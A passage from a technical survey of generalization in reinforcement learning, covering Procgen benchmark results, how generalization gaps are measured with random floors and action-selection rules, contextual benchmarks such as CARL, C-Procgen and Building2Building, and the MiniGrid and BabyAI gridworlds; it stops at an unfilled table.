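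*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) investigated why by measuring how much the internal representation of an image reveals about which training level the agent is on. When PPO used separate networks for the actor and critic on Procgen, this information fell by 20% in the actor and rose by 35% in the critic. Recognizing a level helps the critic because levels differ in how much reward remains. An actor that relies on recognition has learned rules such as "this is level 12, so jump here", which are useless on a new level.

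They also proved a limit on the damage. The generalization gap can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A;L)}$$

where |*L*| is the number of training levels, *D* is twice the largest absolute value that the expected return can have, and *I*(*Z*_A; *L*) is the information in the actor's representation about the identity of the level. In CoinRun, returns go up to 10, so *D* is 20. With 200 levels, the information can't exceed ln 200, or about 5.3, which is the value for an actor that recognizes every level with certainty. The gap is then at most √(4 × 5.3) ≈ 4.6 points out of 10. If the information falls by 20%, the limit drops to 4.1. With 10,000 levels, even perfect recognition allows a gap of only about 0.9. These are ceilings and the real gap may be much smaller, but they show why it helps to add levels and why it helps to make the actor less able to tell them apart.

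### Average pooling

The competition's fourth-placed contestant, ttom, made another improvement that got little notice there. Averaging the output of the network's last image-processing layer before passing it on raised the score and removed most of the network's weights. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, found the same change through a programming mistake. They had meant to prune a whole network, but their code shrank only the layer after the image-processing part, and the agent still played well.

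That layer contains 84% of the 626,256 weights in the standard network. The image-processing part before it produces a stack of small grids, each showing where in the picture some feature appears, and the layer has a separate weight for every cell of every grid. Average pooling replaces each grid with its average. In the double-width network, this reduces the layer's inputs from 4,096 to 64 and the network's total weights from 1.44 million to 0.41 million.

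In easy mode, the largest network with pooling scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest without it, and had 35% fewer weights. At double width, the two kinds of network had similar scores on the training levels, so most of the gain was in generalization. The gain was largest in games where the view is not centred on the player. In BigFish, Trumpp and colleagues shifted all the fish, including the player's, by a few pixels, keeping their relative positions the same. The standard network's choice of action changed considerably, while the pooling network's changed much less. An agent that reacts to absolute positions has to learn the same situation again for each part of the screen, which is difficult with only 200 levels.

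### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) report detailed results under the easy protocol in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HYPER++, represents game states in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits games in which possible futures keep branching with each choice. HYPER++ also keeps the numbers in the network from growing too large, and has the critic predict a distribution over ranges of return instead of a single value.

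Klein and colleagues summarize their results with the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the normalized returns from all games and training runs after the highest and lowest quarters are discarded. The last column below is the plain average over the 16 games, calculated from their score for each game after normalizing it with Procgen's constants.

| Agent | IQM, training levels | IQM, full distribution | Mean, full distribution |
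|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| PPO with HYPER++ | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| PPG | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| PPG with HYPER++ | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The best agent scores about twice as high as plain PPO. Most of that improvement comes from PPG, an algorithm from 2020, which on its own beats PPO with HYPER++. This comparison assumes that PPG had the same budget of 25 million steps that Klein and colleagues give for PPO. Hyperbolic space itself contributes little. In a further set of PPO runs, the full method reached an IQM of 0.40, and a version with the same additions in ordinary space reached 0.35.

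Those runs also show why separate test levels matter for choosing a method, since training scores alone can favor the worse agent. When the team replaced the critic's distribution with the usual single value, the IQM on training levels rose from 0.51 to 0.55, but the IQM on the full distribution fell from 0.40 to 0.33.

It is hard to say whether 0.52 is a record, because papers use different protocols. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the easy protocol but starts the test levels at seed 200, a harmless change that keeps the training levels out of the test. In hard mode, Trumpp and colleagues use 1,000 levels and 100 million steps instead of the standard 500 levels and 200 million steps. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) covers only six of the 16 games, which can change a score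 considerably. Klein and colleagues' best agent has a mean normalized return of 0.62 on those six games and 0.50 on all 16.

The winner of the 2020 competition also scored higher than any agent in the table, reaching 0.61 after only 8 million steps. The scores are not directly comparable, because the competition included four other games and counted the best of three trials. Still, the difference suggests that tuning settings, widening the network and randomly shifting the training images, as the winning team did, can matter as much as a new algorithm. Results can also be hard to reproduce. Klein and colleagues could not match the published scores of the earlier hyperbolic method they built on, and attributed this mainly to seeds missing from its code and differences in software.

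Progress also varies widely between games, which the average doesn't show. In BossFight, the best agent's return is 11.3 on training levels and 10.9 on the full distribution, out of a possible 13. In Maze, it finds the cheese in 91% of training mazes but only 60% of mazes from the full distribution, where a blind agent finds it in about 50%. In Heist, where the player has to collect keys and open locks in a maze, the best agent's return on the full distribution is 3.55, compared with 3.5 for the blind agent.

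## What the gap between training and test scores measures

A small generalization gap can mean that what an agent learned carries over to new levels, or that the agent plays badly on both training and new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games and found both cases. In StarPilot, agents with the standard network averaged 17.40 on training levels and 17.23 on held-out levels, a gap of 0.17. In BossFight, they averaged 0.42 and 0.37, a gap of 0.05. Random button presses score about 1.7 in StarPilot and 0.1 in BossFight, where the best possible return is 13. The StarPilot agents had therefore learned something that carried over to new levels, while the BossFight agents had hardly learned to play. Cobbe and colleagues also noticed in Procgen's first results that some gaps were small only because the agents did poorly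 on both sets.

An agent that scores lower on new levels can still have the smaller gap. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) compared several methods under Procgen's easy protocol. In Heist, IDAAC (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) averaged a return of 4.5 on training levels and 3.5 on new ones, a gap of 1.0. Their own method, ExpGen, averaged 9.4 and 7.4, a gap of 2.0. Heist gives a reward of 10 for collecting the gem and nothing otherwise, so IDAAC succeeded on 35% of new levels and ExpGen on 74%.

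Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to report the gap in addition to the held-out return. The gap can help researchers choose between two methods with similar held-out returns, or help someone who mainly wants to avoid a large drop in performance after training. In many games, the gap is small. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared seven algorithms on Procgen and found that in many games, held-out scores rose almost point for point with training scores.

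### The random floor

A small gap between training and test scores can mean that an agent generalizes well or that it does equally badly on both sets of levels. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what an agent would score without learning anything. Keshari measured this with a random floor, the return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels, which takes only minutes to compute.

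The study covers 48 agents built on two networks, with three training runs for each network in each game. One is the standard network, and the other is a feature pyramid network (FPN), which combines image features at several scales. The agents trained on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number. Keshari then tested them on the training levels and on 100 held-out levels, using three random draws of 128 episodes from each set. The random agent played the same draws.

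Procgen's normalized return uses the score of a blind agent as its low reference point, but this is a single value for each game. The score of random play can differ between the training and held-out levels, because one set may happen to be easier. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels, so an agent that had learned nothing would have a gap of 0.39. In CoinRun, random play scored 0.34 higher on the held-out levels.

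Subtracting the floor from each score corrects for this. The trained Heist agents averaged 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on held-out levels, a gap of 1.54. They scored 0.88 above the floor for training levels and 0.27 below the floor for held-out levels, so the corrected gap is 1.15. The correction is rough because each floor has a standard error of about 0.24.

### Sampled and most probable actions

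PPO trains a network to give a probability to each of Procgen's 15 actions. At test time, the agent can sample an action according to these probabilities, as it does in training, or always take the most probable one, which researchers call greedy action selection. Keshari tested every agent both ways. These are the average returns on held-out levels:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled action | Most probable action |
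|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In all six Miner training runs, the same trained networks score either five times as much as random play or about half as much, depending on the rule for choosing actions. Someone who saw only the lower score, 0.60, would conclude that the agents had learned nothing useful. In Heist, agents complete about 29% of held-out levels when they sample actions, but only 5% when they take the most probable one. Random play completes 32%.

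The rule for choosing actions also changes the gap. In Heist, the gap is 1.54 when the agent samples its actions and 0.71 when it takes the most probable one. The smaller gap isn't evidence of better generalization, because the training and test scores in that case, 1.16 and 0.45, are both well below the floor.

Agents in FruitBot and BossFight mostly did better when they took the most probable action than when they sampled from the policy, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. The choice of rule matters little when one action has nearly all the probability. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) reports similar results under both rules and gives such concentrated probability as one reason.

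Keshari suggests that a trained agent can do worse than chance because it repeats a failing sequence of moves, though the study does not isolate the cause. Suppose that at one square of a new maze, an agent gives 40% probability to a step right and 35% to a step left, and at the next square to the right it gives 40% to left and 35% to right. If it always takes the most probable action, it walks back and forth between the two squares until time runs out, whereas an agent that samples from these probabilities soon gets away.

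*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows this failure in a very simple task. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each mistake. When a DQN agent guessed wrong on a new picture, it kept repeating that answer. Two modified agents had the same training scores but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked down its list of answers in order of confidence. An agent that has mastered its training pictures never needs a second guess in training, so training does not teach it to make a good one.

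ExpGen uses this idea. Ten networks vote on each action, and if too few agree, another network takes over for a few steps. That network is trained only to visit as many different places as possible, a skill that transfers well to new mazes. ExpGen found the cheese in 83% of new mazes, compared with 56% for PPO. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploring network with random actions, the success rate was 62%, so randomness alone explains only a small part of the gain. ExpGen requires training eleven networks instead of one.

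### Longer training in Heist

Keshari also trained agents in three of the games for 25 million steps. In Heist, the average return on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, about twice the random floor of 3.15. The average return on held-out levels rose only from 2.88 to 3.00, still slightly below the floor. The gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94 entirely because the agents got better at the training levels.

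The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training time was not the only difference. But Zisselman and colleagues found much the same with PPO in Heist, where going from 25 million to 50 million steps raised the training score from 6.1 to 7.97 and the score on new levels only from 2.4 to 2.54. ExpGen's score of 7.4 shows that 200 training levels are enough to do far better.

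### Entropy and actions with the same effect

The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

Policy entropy is 0 if one action has all the probability, and at most ln 15 ≈ 2.71 in Procgen. High entropy late in training does not always mean that the agent has failed to learn what to do. Keshari set a warning line at 2.0, and the agents in six of the eight games were over it. In four of those six (FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball), agents that sampled their actions still scored clearly above the random floor on held-out levels.

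One reason is that many of the 15 actions do the same thing. Procgen's package page, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, explains that the actions are button combinations. In Miner, three of them move the player left. An agent that is certain to move left but divides its probability equally among those three actions still has an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Keshari looked for actions with the same effect by copying 400 game states per game, trying all 15 actions from each, and comparing the pictures and rewards over five steps. The number of distinct actions ranged from 4 in FruitBot to 11 in StarPilot. Between 32% and 66% of the policy's entropy came from actions that had the same effect in that state. In Miner, adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions cut the entropy from 2.08 to 0.72. PPO's bonus for unpredictable behaviour also keeps entropy up, and spreading probability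 over equivalent actions doesn't lower an agent's reward.

Duplicate actions might also explain why always choosing the most probable action gives poor results. If three leftward actions have 15% each and a single upward action has 20%, the agent goes up, although it gives 45% to going left. Keshari tried a rule that first adds up the probabilities of equivalent actions and then picks the most probable group. This didn't help, and the scores of 0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist were still below the floor. The check is imperfect because some actions are equivalent only in certain states, but it suggests that duplicate actions are unlikely to be the main cause.

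### What twelve codebases do

Keshari also examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO and similar algorithms. In nine of these, the test code either inherits sampling as a default setting or reuses the sampling step from training. The other two, including the average-pooling project of Trumpp and colleagues, explicitly specify sampling.

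Anyone who writes new test code may well have the agent take its most probable action instead of sampling one. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the guide to a widely used software library, suggests trying this with PPO because it often improves performance. In Miner, it would have lowered the score from 5.93 to 0.60.

Six of the eleven projects take their test scores from episodes played during training and report a running average. The agents don't learn from these episodes, so the test levels remain unseen. But the network changes during the averaging period, so the average mixes scores from several versions of it. If the return rises steadily from 6 to 8 over that period, the reported score is about 7, while the final agent scores 8. All six projects measure training scores the same way, which removes part of the error from the gap, but not all of it if the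 two scores rise at different speeds.

Machado and colleagues recommended averaging scores during training for Atari, over the last 100 training episodes, because this penalizes agents whose performance suddenly collapses. The average measures how well an agent performs while it learns, whereas a generalization test usually measures the finished agent. Keshari did not measure how much the two measurements differ in these projects and does not say that any published result is wrong.

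### How many levels a test needs

A held-out score is an estimate from a sample of levels, and another sample would give a different result. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independently drawn levels, playing each once, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A success rate of 50% measured on 100 levels has a standard error of √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between 40% and 60%. In a game that gives a reward of 10 for success, the standard error is 0.5 points of return, which is more than the difference between the two floors in Heist. Halving the error requires 400 levels.

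Replaying the same levels is not a substitute for more levels. If an agent always solves half of 100 levels and always fails the rest, 384 episodes on them give no more information about the generator than one episode per level. The formula with *n* = 384 would give an error of 2.6 points, but the real error is still 5 points. This applies to Keshari's own test, which has 384 episodes on 100 held-out levels, although comparing the agent with a random agent on the same levels cancels some of the error.

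Stable-Baselines3's guide suggests 5 to 20 episodes for routine checks during training. At a 50% success rate, that gives a standard error of 11 to 22 percentage points, which is small enough to spot a broken agent but too large to compare two good ones. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) tested each of their CoinRun agents on 500 new levels, which reduces the standard error to 2.2 points. They measured generalization by the average return on those levels, not by the gap between training and test scores.

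Keshari's comparison of the two networks in Heist shows how this error can change a conclusion. After 25 million steps, the FPN had a gap of 3.41 and the standard network one of 4.47. On held-out levels, the FPN scored about 3.3 and the standard network 2.7. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two networks were equally good, and many researchers call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. The *p*-value for the held-out scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the three draws of levels Keshari used, so the same networks would have given a significant result with one draw and not with another.

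The FPN had a significantly smaller gap between training and held-out scores on every draw, but this is weak evidence that it generalizes better. Over a third of the difference between the two networks' gaps came from the FPN's lower training score, and both networks' held-out scores were close to a random policy's.

### Limits and a checklist

The study covers one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, with only three training runs per network in most cases. The agents trained for 8 million steps were weak, with a mean normalized return of 0.19 on held-out levels, probably because training was short and Keshari left out the usual rescaling of rewards. The contrast between the two action rules may be smaller in well-trained agents. After 25 million steps, taking the most probable action did slightly better than sampling in StarPilot and FruitBot, though it still scored only 0.92 in Heist.

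The random floor is also easy to beat. In Dodgeball, the agents score 1.09, clearly above the floor of 0.47 but below the 1.5 that a blind agent gets. In CoinRun, they score 5.72, far above the floor but only a little above the blind agent's 5.

Keshari's recommendations for reporting a gap are cheap to follow:

- Test one fixed version of the agent.
- State how it chooses actions, and use the same rule on both sets of levels.
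- Fix the seed of every random draw in the test, including the choice of levels.
- Measure the random floor on both sets, with the same program and the same draws.
- Choose the statistical tests in advance, and correct for the number of games. With eight independent games and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.
- If entropy is high, compare the agent with the floor before concluding that training failed.

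Much of this was already good practice. Atari researchers have long scaled scores so that random play counts as zero, and Procgen uses a blind agent as a baseline. Existing guides cover how to choose statistical tests in reinforcement learning. Keshari adds separate measurements of chance performance on training and held-out levels, and evidence that most projects never explicitly chose the action rule used to produce their scores.

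## Benchmarks that expose the parameters behind each level

In Heist, PPO agents score no better than random play on new levels, but researchers can't tell why from Procgen's scores. The mazes may be too large, the locks too many or the layouts too unfamiliar. To find out, researchers would have to change one of these while holding the others fixed, which they can't do by choosing a seed. Other benchmarks let researchers directly set the parameters that define each level.

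### Contextual Markov decision processes

The contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015, describes a whole family of levels at once. Kirk and colleagues write it as

$$(S,\; A,\; O,\; R,\; T,\; C,\; \phi,\; p(s\mid c),\; p(c))$$

where *C* is the set of possible contexts. When an episode starts, the environment draws a context *c* from the distribution *p*(*c*) and then a starting state from *p*(*s*|*c*). The context stays fixed until the episode ends. The transition function *T*, the reward function *R* and the observation function φ, which turns states from *S* into the observations in *O* that the agent receives, all depend on *c*. Only the set of actions *A* is the same on every level.

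Each Procgen game is one such process, with the seed as its context. During training, *p*(*c*) is uniform over the 200 training seeds, and during testing it is uniform over all possible seeds. The definition does not specify whether the agent can see the context.

Kirk and colleagues list 55 environments in which researchers can test generalization, and most of them vary in more than one way:

| What the context changes | Example | Environments |
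|---|---|---|
| Starting state | position of the walls | 42 |
| Observations | colours, camera angle | 29 |
| Rewards | which object to fetch | 20 |
| Dynamics | gravity, friction | 19 |

Rearranging or repainting objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. If the reward varies between levels, the agent needs some way to find out what the current level's goal is.

### What a seed cannot control

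A seed determines every detail of a level, but its value doesn't indicate what the level contains. Seeds 7 and 8 can produce mazes with nothing in common, so a researcher can't pick seeds that give larger mazes or more enemies. Kirk and colleagues argue that the only real choice left is how many levels the agent trains on. The options are a single level, a small set such as Procgen's 200, or everything the generator can make except some held-out levels. They consider the last option a weak test, since it shows little more than that the agent hasn't memorized its levels, but they still want the field to adopt it in place of testing agents on their training environment.

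Researchers can partly get around the problem by labelling levels after generating them. Sorting Heist levels by maze size, for example, would show whether agents fail mainly in large mazes. But large mazes may also have more locks, and separating the two effects requires changing the generator. Procgen's easy and hard modes give only crude control because some easy levels are harder than some hard ones, as *C-Procgen* points out (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023).

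Kirk and colleagues would keep generators, which are often the only practical source of enough variety. They recommend that the researcher set the important parameters and the program generate the fine detail. Their examples include Obstacle Tower and MiniHack.

In *CARL*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) object more strongly, arguing that generated suites test representation learning (how well an agent extracts useful information from its observations) better than they test generalization. In Procgen's Maze, the picture shows the whole maze, so an agent that could reliably pick out the mouse, the cheese and the walls would know the context. They also note that Cobbe and colleagues used Procgen to show that one image-processing network was better than another. This shows that perception matters in Procgen, but ExpGen's results in new mazes suggest that exploration matters too.

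### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

A researcher who controls the parameters can decide exactly how the test levels differ from the training levels. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, the context consists of friction and gravity. On every training level, one of the two equals 1 and the other lies between 0.5 and 1. If friction is plotted against gravity, the training levels form two lines that meet at the point (1, 1).

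| Friction | Gravity | Compared with training | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | the pair occurs in training | interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | familiar values, new pair | combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | familiar values, new pair | combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | friction out of range | extrapolation |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | both out of range | extrapolation |

Kirk and colleagues also define combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as testing inside the convex hull of the training set (the smallest shape without dents that contains it). Their own example doesn't fit this definition. The hull of the two training lines is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, but they add up to 1.4 and 1.0 at the two combinatorial test points, so both points lie outside it. The labels in the table come from checking each parameter's range separately.

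The shape of the training set matters as well as its size. If friction and gravity both varied freely between 0.5 and 1 during training, testing on any pair in that square would be ordinary interpolation. When training covers only the two lines, the agent never encounters low friction and low gravity together, so it can't learn how they interact.

Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest for parameters with a natural order, such as gravity or the number of enemies, and extrapolation to be hardest for parameters without one, such as colour scheme. There is no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly, so an agent would need built-in knowledge, experience from related tasks or a way to adapt during the episode.

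### One policy for every level

Some tests require more than any agent can do with the information it gets. To rule these out, Irpan and Song propose the principle of unchanged optimality, under which a single policy must be optimal on every training and test level. Image classification meets this requirement because a photograph has only one correct label. CoinRun's random backgrounds also meet it, because the best action doesn't depend on the background.

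Changing gravity without telling the agent can break the principle. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, a later version of the CARL paper, use a simulated pendulum in which a motor has to swing a rod upright and keep it there. For a rod of length *l* and mass *m*, at an angle θ from upright, gravity *g* and the motor's torque *u* give an angular acceleration of

$$\frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,u$$

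Suppose a rod of 1 metre and 1 kilogram is at rest, 30 degrees from upright. The motor must apply a torque of 2.5 newton metres to stop it from falling if *g* is 10, and 1.25 if *g* is 5. An agent that sees only the rod's angle and speed gets the same observation in both cases and can't know which torque to apply.

Showing the agent the value of *g* restores the principle, because one policy can then contain a different rule for each gravity. Memory can also restore it, because an agent that remembers its previous observation and action can work out *g* from the change in the rod's speed. If the motor is off for 0.05 seconds, the rod reaches about 0.38 radians per second under the stronger gravity and half that under the weaker. Irpan and Song cite an experiment in which a network with memory, trained under randomized physics, learned to encode the physics in its internal state.

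Benjamins and colleagues prove a related theorem, that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input. The proof depends on whether two contexts share a state in which their best actions differ. If they do, a policy without access to the context must act suboptimally in at least one of them. Otherwise, one such policy can be optimal in both.

In the simplest example, an action earns a reward of 10 in one context and 1 in another. If a second action does the reverse and the contexts are equally likely, an agent that sees the context can earn 10 every time, while one that doesn't averages 5.5 whichever action it takes.

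Irpan and Song acknowledge that a policy with a good average over all levels may be enough. Such a policy exists even when the context is hidden. A robot that works fairly well on any floor is useful, even if a policy specialized for each floor would do better.

But hidden contexts make the generalization gap harder to interpret. In the same example, suppose three of four training levels have the first context. The best policy for these levels always takes the first action and averages 7.75. It averages 5.5 on the full distribution, a gap of 2.25, even though no agent without access to the context could do better on new levels. Irpan and Song warn that such a benchmark comes closer to testing memorization, because the best policy for the training set is no longer the one the researcher wants.

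### CARL: agents with and without access to the context

CARL adds adjustable parameters to 20 existing environments, including balancing and walking tasks, *Super Mario* levels and a task in which the agent designs RNA molecules. The 2022 version has 145 parameters, almost all of which affect the dynamics. Researchers choose a range for each parameter and decide whether the agent sees its value.

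Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the standard pendulum, a simple task, and then multiplied one parameter at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the range of starting angles or speeds made little difference, but the agent did badly under many changes to gravity, the simulation's time step, or the rod's length or maximum speed. Some of these versions may be impossible for any agent, so a low return on them isn't necessarily a failure to generalize.

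To allow for this, they measured the optimality gap, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return, averaged over contexts. The best possible return is often unknown, so they estimated it by training a specialist for each context. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced, they drew 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75. They trained one general agent on all 64 lengths, without showing it the length, and one specialist on each.

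The general agent scored at least 30 points lower than the specialists on these same lengths and completed about 40% fewer episodes. Because the test used no new lengths, this loss is not a failure to generalize to new levels. It may be due to the hidden length or to the difficulty of learning 64 versions of a task at once.

Other experiments compared agents that saw the context with agents that did not, and the results were mixed:

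| Task | What varied | Effect of seeing the context |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | viscosity, 1 to 2.5 times the default | faster, more stable learning and a higher final return |
| Pendulum | length, 1 to 2.2 times the default | no clear difference in average return |
| *Super Mario* | level layout, with 16 training and 16 test levels | same progress on training levels, more on test levels |
| CartPole | pole length and time between updates | more success when updates were far apart |

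In Walker, some agents saw every parameter, including those that never changed, and others saw only the viscosity. Only the second group avoided a large drop in test performance. In Pendulum, some training runs with every parameter visible never produced a useful policy. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a good policy exists for an agent that sees the context, but not that training will find it.

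When gravity and pole length varied together, agents that did not see the context did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel, so the agent doesn't need to know either value. The pendulum equation supports this only in part, because doubling both *g* and *l* leaves the gravity term unchanged but cuts the effect of the motor's torque to a quarter.

They also tried the types of split that Kirk and colleagues describe, training CartPole agents on 1,000 contexts drawn from differently shaped regions. Agents trained on a rectangular region did fairly well inside it and in large areas outside it, especially if they saw the context. But agents could not reliably handle new combinations of familiar values, whether or not they saw the context.

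### Adjustable parameters for Procgen

C-Procgen is a version of Procgen in which researchers can read and set parameters such as the player's speed, the size of the maze or the number of enemies. Tan and colleagues changed the source code of all 16 games to expose these parameters. They counted over 200 of them in 2023 and over 100 in a 2024 paper. Each step takes about 10% longer than in Procgen.

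In *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (2024), Tan, Wang and Wang trained PPO agents on nine of the games with unlimited levels. The agents mastered easy contexts before hard ones, although the generator produced each context equally often throughout. This supports Cobbe and colleagues' explanation of why larger training sets can raise training scores. Some practice was also wasted, because for much of the training, most of the agents' experience came from hard contexts, while the learning signal was strongest on easier ones.

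Tan and colleagues then removed some contexts from training but still tested the agents on them. The agents often did well on these unseen contexts. In CoinRun, however, removing one group of contexts stalled learning, while removing another raised the overall score, possibly because its levels were too hard to learn from. An experiment that varies only the number of seeds would probably miss these effects, because a random sample of 200 levels has roughly the same mix of contexts as a larger one.

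In Leaper, the player crosses a road and then a river. In the original easy mode, the road and the river always have the same number of lanes, from none to three. No seed produces a level with three road lanes and one water lane, so standard Procgen can't test whether an agent can handle this new combination of familiar parts.

Tan and colleagues trained on such combinations. When they added six to the original four, the learning signal began to shift towards the hardest levels at around 2 million steps. With only the original four, it had not concentrated there even after 25 million steps. Using all 16 combinations also sped up learning, but by less.

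With so much freedom, two teams may never run the same test. Tan and colleagues list the lack of a standard split between training and test contexts among C-Procgen's limitations. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses C-Procgen to plan training instead. It grades 300 Leaper levels as easy, medium or hard on each of four measures, such as the number of car lanes. This gives 3⁴ = 81 groups, with fewer than four levels each on average. The agent starts in the easiest group and moves on to groups that are one grade harder on one measure.

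### Building2Building

Most adjustable benchmarks use games or simulated robots. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux et al., 2026) instead uses heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Its dataset has 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types, from houses to medium-sized offices. For the commercial buildings, the generator varies features such as size, insulation, window area and air leakage within limits that suit the local climate. The team keeps 10% of the buildings at each location for testing.

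The agent controls equipment such as fans and heaters. It loses reward when a room's temperature differs from the target and, in some tasks, when it uses energy. Four kinds of test change the goal, the building's physics, the available controls or the type of building. In one test of new controls, an agent trains controlling only air flow and then also has to set the air's temperature, which raises the number of values it controls from 5 to 10.

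Taboga and colleagues tested generalization to changes in physics on 100 held-out houses, using three kinds of PPO agent without memory. They trained a specialist on each test house and two general agents on many other houses. One general agent also received some facts about the house, such as its floor area and construction year. The specialists did best by a wide margin, followed by the general agent with these facts, then the one without them. Both general agents usually kept the temperature near the target but failed in a few houses.

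Seeing part of the context therefore helped, but it is unclear why the specialists did so much better. The better-informed general agent still didn't see the insulation, which the year of construction indicates only roughly, and it had to learn one policy for all the houses. The houses also share a single climate zone, so the result does not show how well the agents would perform in other climates.

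A specialist's performance is not always a good estimate of the best possible performance. Taboga and colleagues divide an agent's return by that of an ordinary automatic controller. Returns are negative, so a score below 1 means the agent did better than the controller. In separate runs on eight houses with a constant target temperature, the specialists had a median score of 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other. In the second season, PPO did worse than the controller in all eight houses, even though it had trained on each of them. An optimality gap calculated from these specialists would make a general agent look much better than it is.

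## Gridworld frameworks for building custom splits

A gridworld is a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. In a small gridworld, a researcher can calculate the best possible return exactly instead of estimating it from specialist agents. A 12 × 12 board has only 144 positions, so a program can work backwards from the goal to find the best move from each.

Gridworlds also run fast on ordinary computers. The agent can receive the contents of each square as numbers, so it has little to learn about vision. The rules are short enough that a researcher can change one without changing the rest. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a small navigation task. In one variant the agent starts on the right side of the board instead of at the bottom, and in another the obstacles move.

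A third variant changes the rewards. The penalty for each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the reward for reaching the target falls from 10 to 1. An agent that reaches the target in 20 moves has a return of 9.998 under the old rewards and −1 under the new ones, although it behaves identically. For a change like this, the success rate is a better measure of generalization than the return.

### MiniGrid

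*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes the most widely used of these frameworks. Each square in MiniGrid is empty or holds one object, such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, declare that it is done, or pick up, drop or toggle an object. It observes the squares in front of it, the direction it faces, and a written "mission" such as "go to the red ball".

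The usual view covers 7 × 7 squares. As *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) explains, each square appears as three numbers, for the object's type, its colour and its status. The agent earns a reward only if it completes the mission. If it takes *n* steps out of a maximum of *N*, the reward is

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{n}{N}$$

so with a limit of 100 steps, success after 10 steps earns 0.91 and success after 30 earns 0.73.

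The generator for a simple task is a Python function of a few lines that creates an empty grid, draws the outer walls, puts the goal in a corner and places the agent on a square determined by the seed. To build a custom split, a researcher can add a rule to this function, such as one that excludes red keys from all training rooms.

MiniGrid's simplicity limits the kinds of world it can represent, and its Python code is slower than the C++ engines behind some other simulators. XLand-MiniGrid, a related suite, runs on GPUs.

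### BabyAI

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau et al., 2018) uses MiniGrid to study how agents learn to follow instructions. Its grammar produces about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions from a small vocabulary. Each object description has an article ("a" or "the"), one of six colours or none, one of four types, and one of four locations, such as "on your left", or none. That makes 2 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 280 descriptions. The agent can be told to go to an object, pick it up, open it if it is a door, or put it next to another, which gives 59,360 simple commands. Joining up to four of these with "and", "then" and "after" gives the full number. Many instructions differ only in using "a" instead of "the".

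The platform has 19 tasks, ordered by which of 13 skills they require. The easiest, GoToObj, puts the agent in a room with a single object. The hardest, BossLevel, requires all 13 skills, including finding keys that the instruction doesn't mention. The team measured how much practice an agent needed to succeed in 99% of episodes, either by imitating a scripted expert or by reinforcement learning with PPO:

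| Task | Demonstrations to imitate | Reinforcement learning episodes |
|---|---|---|
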